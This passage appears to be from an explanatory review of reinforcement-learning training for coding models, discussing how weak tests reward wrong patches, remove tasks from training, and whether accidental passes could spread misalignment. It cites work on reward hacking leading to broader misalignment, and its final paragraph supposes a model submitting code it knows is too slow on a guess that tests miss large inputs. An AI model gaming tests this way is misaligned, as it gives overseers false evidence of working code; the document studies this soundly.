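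The training method also makes false positives unusually harmful. Once all eight rollouts pass a task, the system permanently removes it from training. By step 250, it had removed 40.9% of tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones. If some of those passes came from wrong patches, the model lost the chance to practise on tasks it had not learned to solve. The gain from stronger tests may come partly from keeping these tasks in training and partly from no longer rewarding wrong patches.

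Liu and colleagues interpret the difference between 40.9% and 29.0% as an estimate of how much apparent mastery was false. That is reasonable only if the new tests reject few correct patches, because rejecting correct patches would also make tasks leave training more slowly.

Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use one training run per condition, so another pair of runs might give a somewhat different gap. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to choose among checkpoints, which matters less here because the claim is that one early score beat every later score from the other run.

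Training with the original tests still improved the model overall. The untrained model scored 47.4%, and training on tasks with known gaps in their tests added about eight points. In a separate run on a different set of 3,606 tasks, the team reached 62.0% after correcting faults in the training system, without changing the tests. Other parts of the training set-up can therefore matter as much as the tests.

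### Whether accidental passes could spread other misbehaviour

Weak tests may affect more than a model's accuracy. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) found that a model that learned to hack its rewards could also become misaligned in much broader ways. If accidental passes had the same effect, a weak test suite would be a serious problem even if it barely reduced accuracy.

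Zhang suggests a reason to doubt this. The wider misbehaviour seems to depend on the model associating hacking with cheating, and an honest mistake does not carry that association. When a model tries to solve a problem, overlooks a case and passes anyway, GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, including the mistake. That may teach the model to overlook the case again, but it is unlikely to teach it to deceive in other situations. Zhang did not test this explanation, and the experiment measured only whether programs worked.

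The boundary between the two is also less clear in training than in theory. If a model's reasoning identifies its program as too slow for large inputs, but the model submits it on the guess that the tests contain only small ones, passing reinforces reasoning about what the tests will miss.
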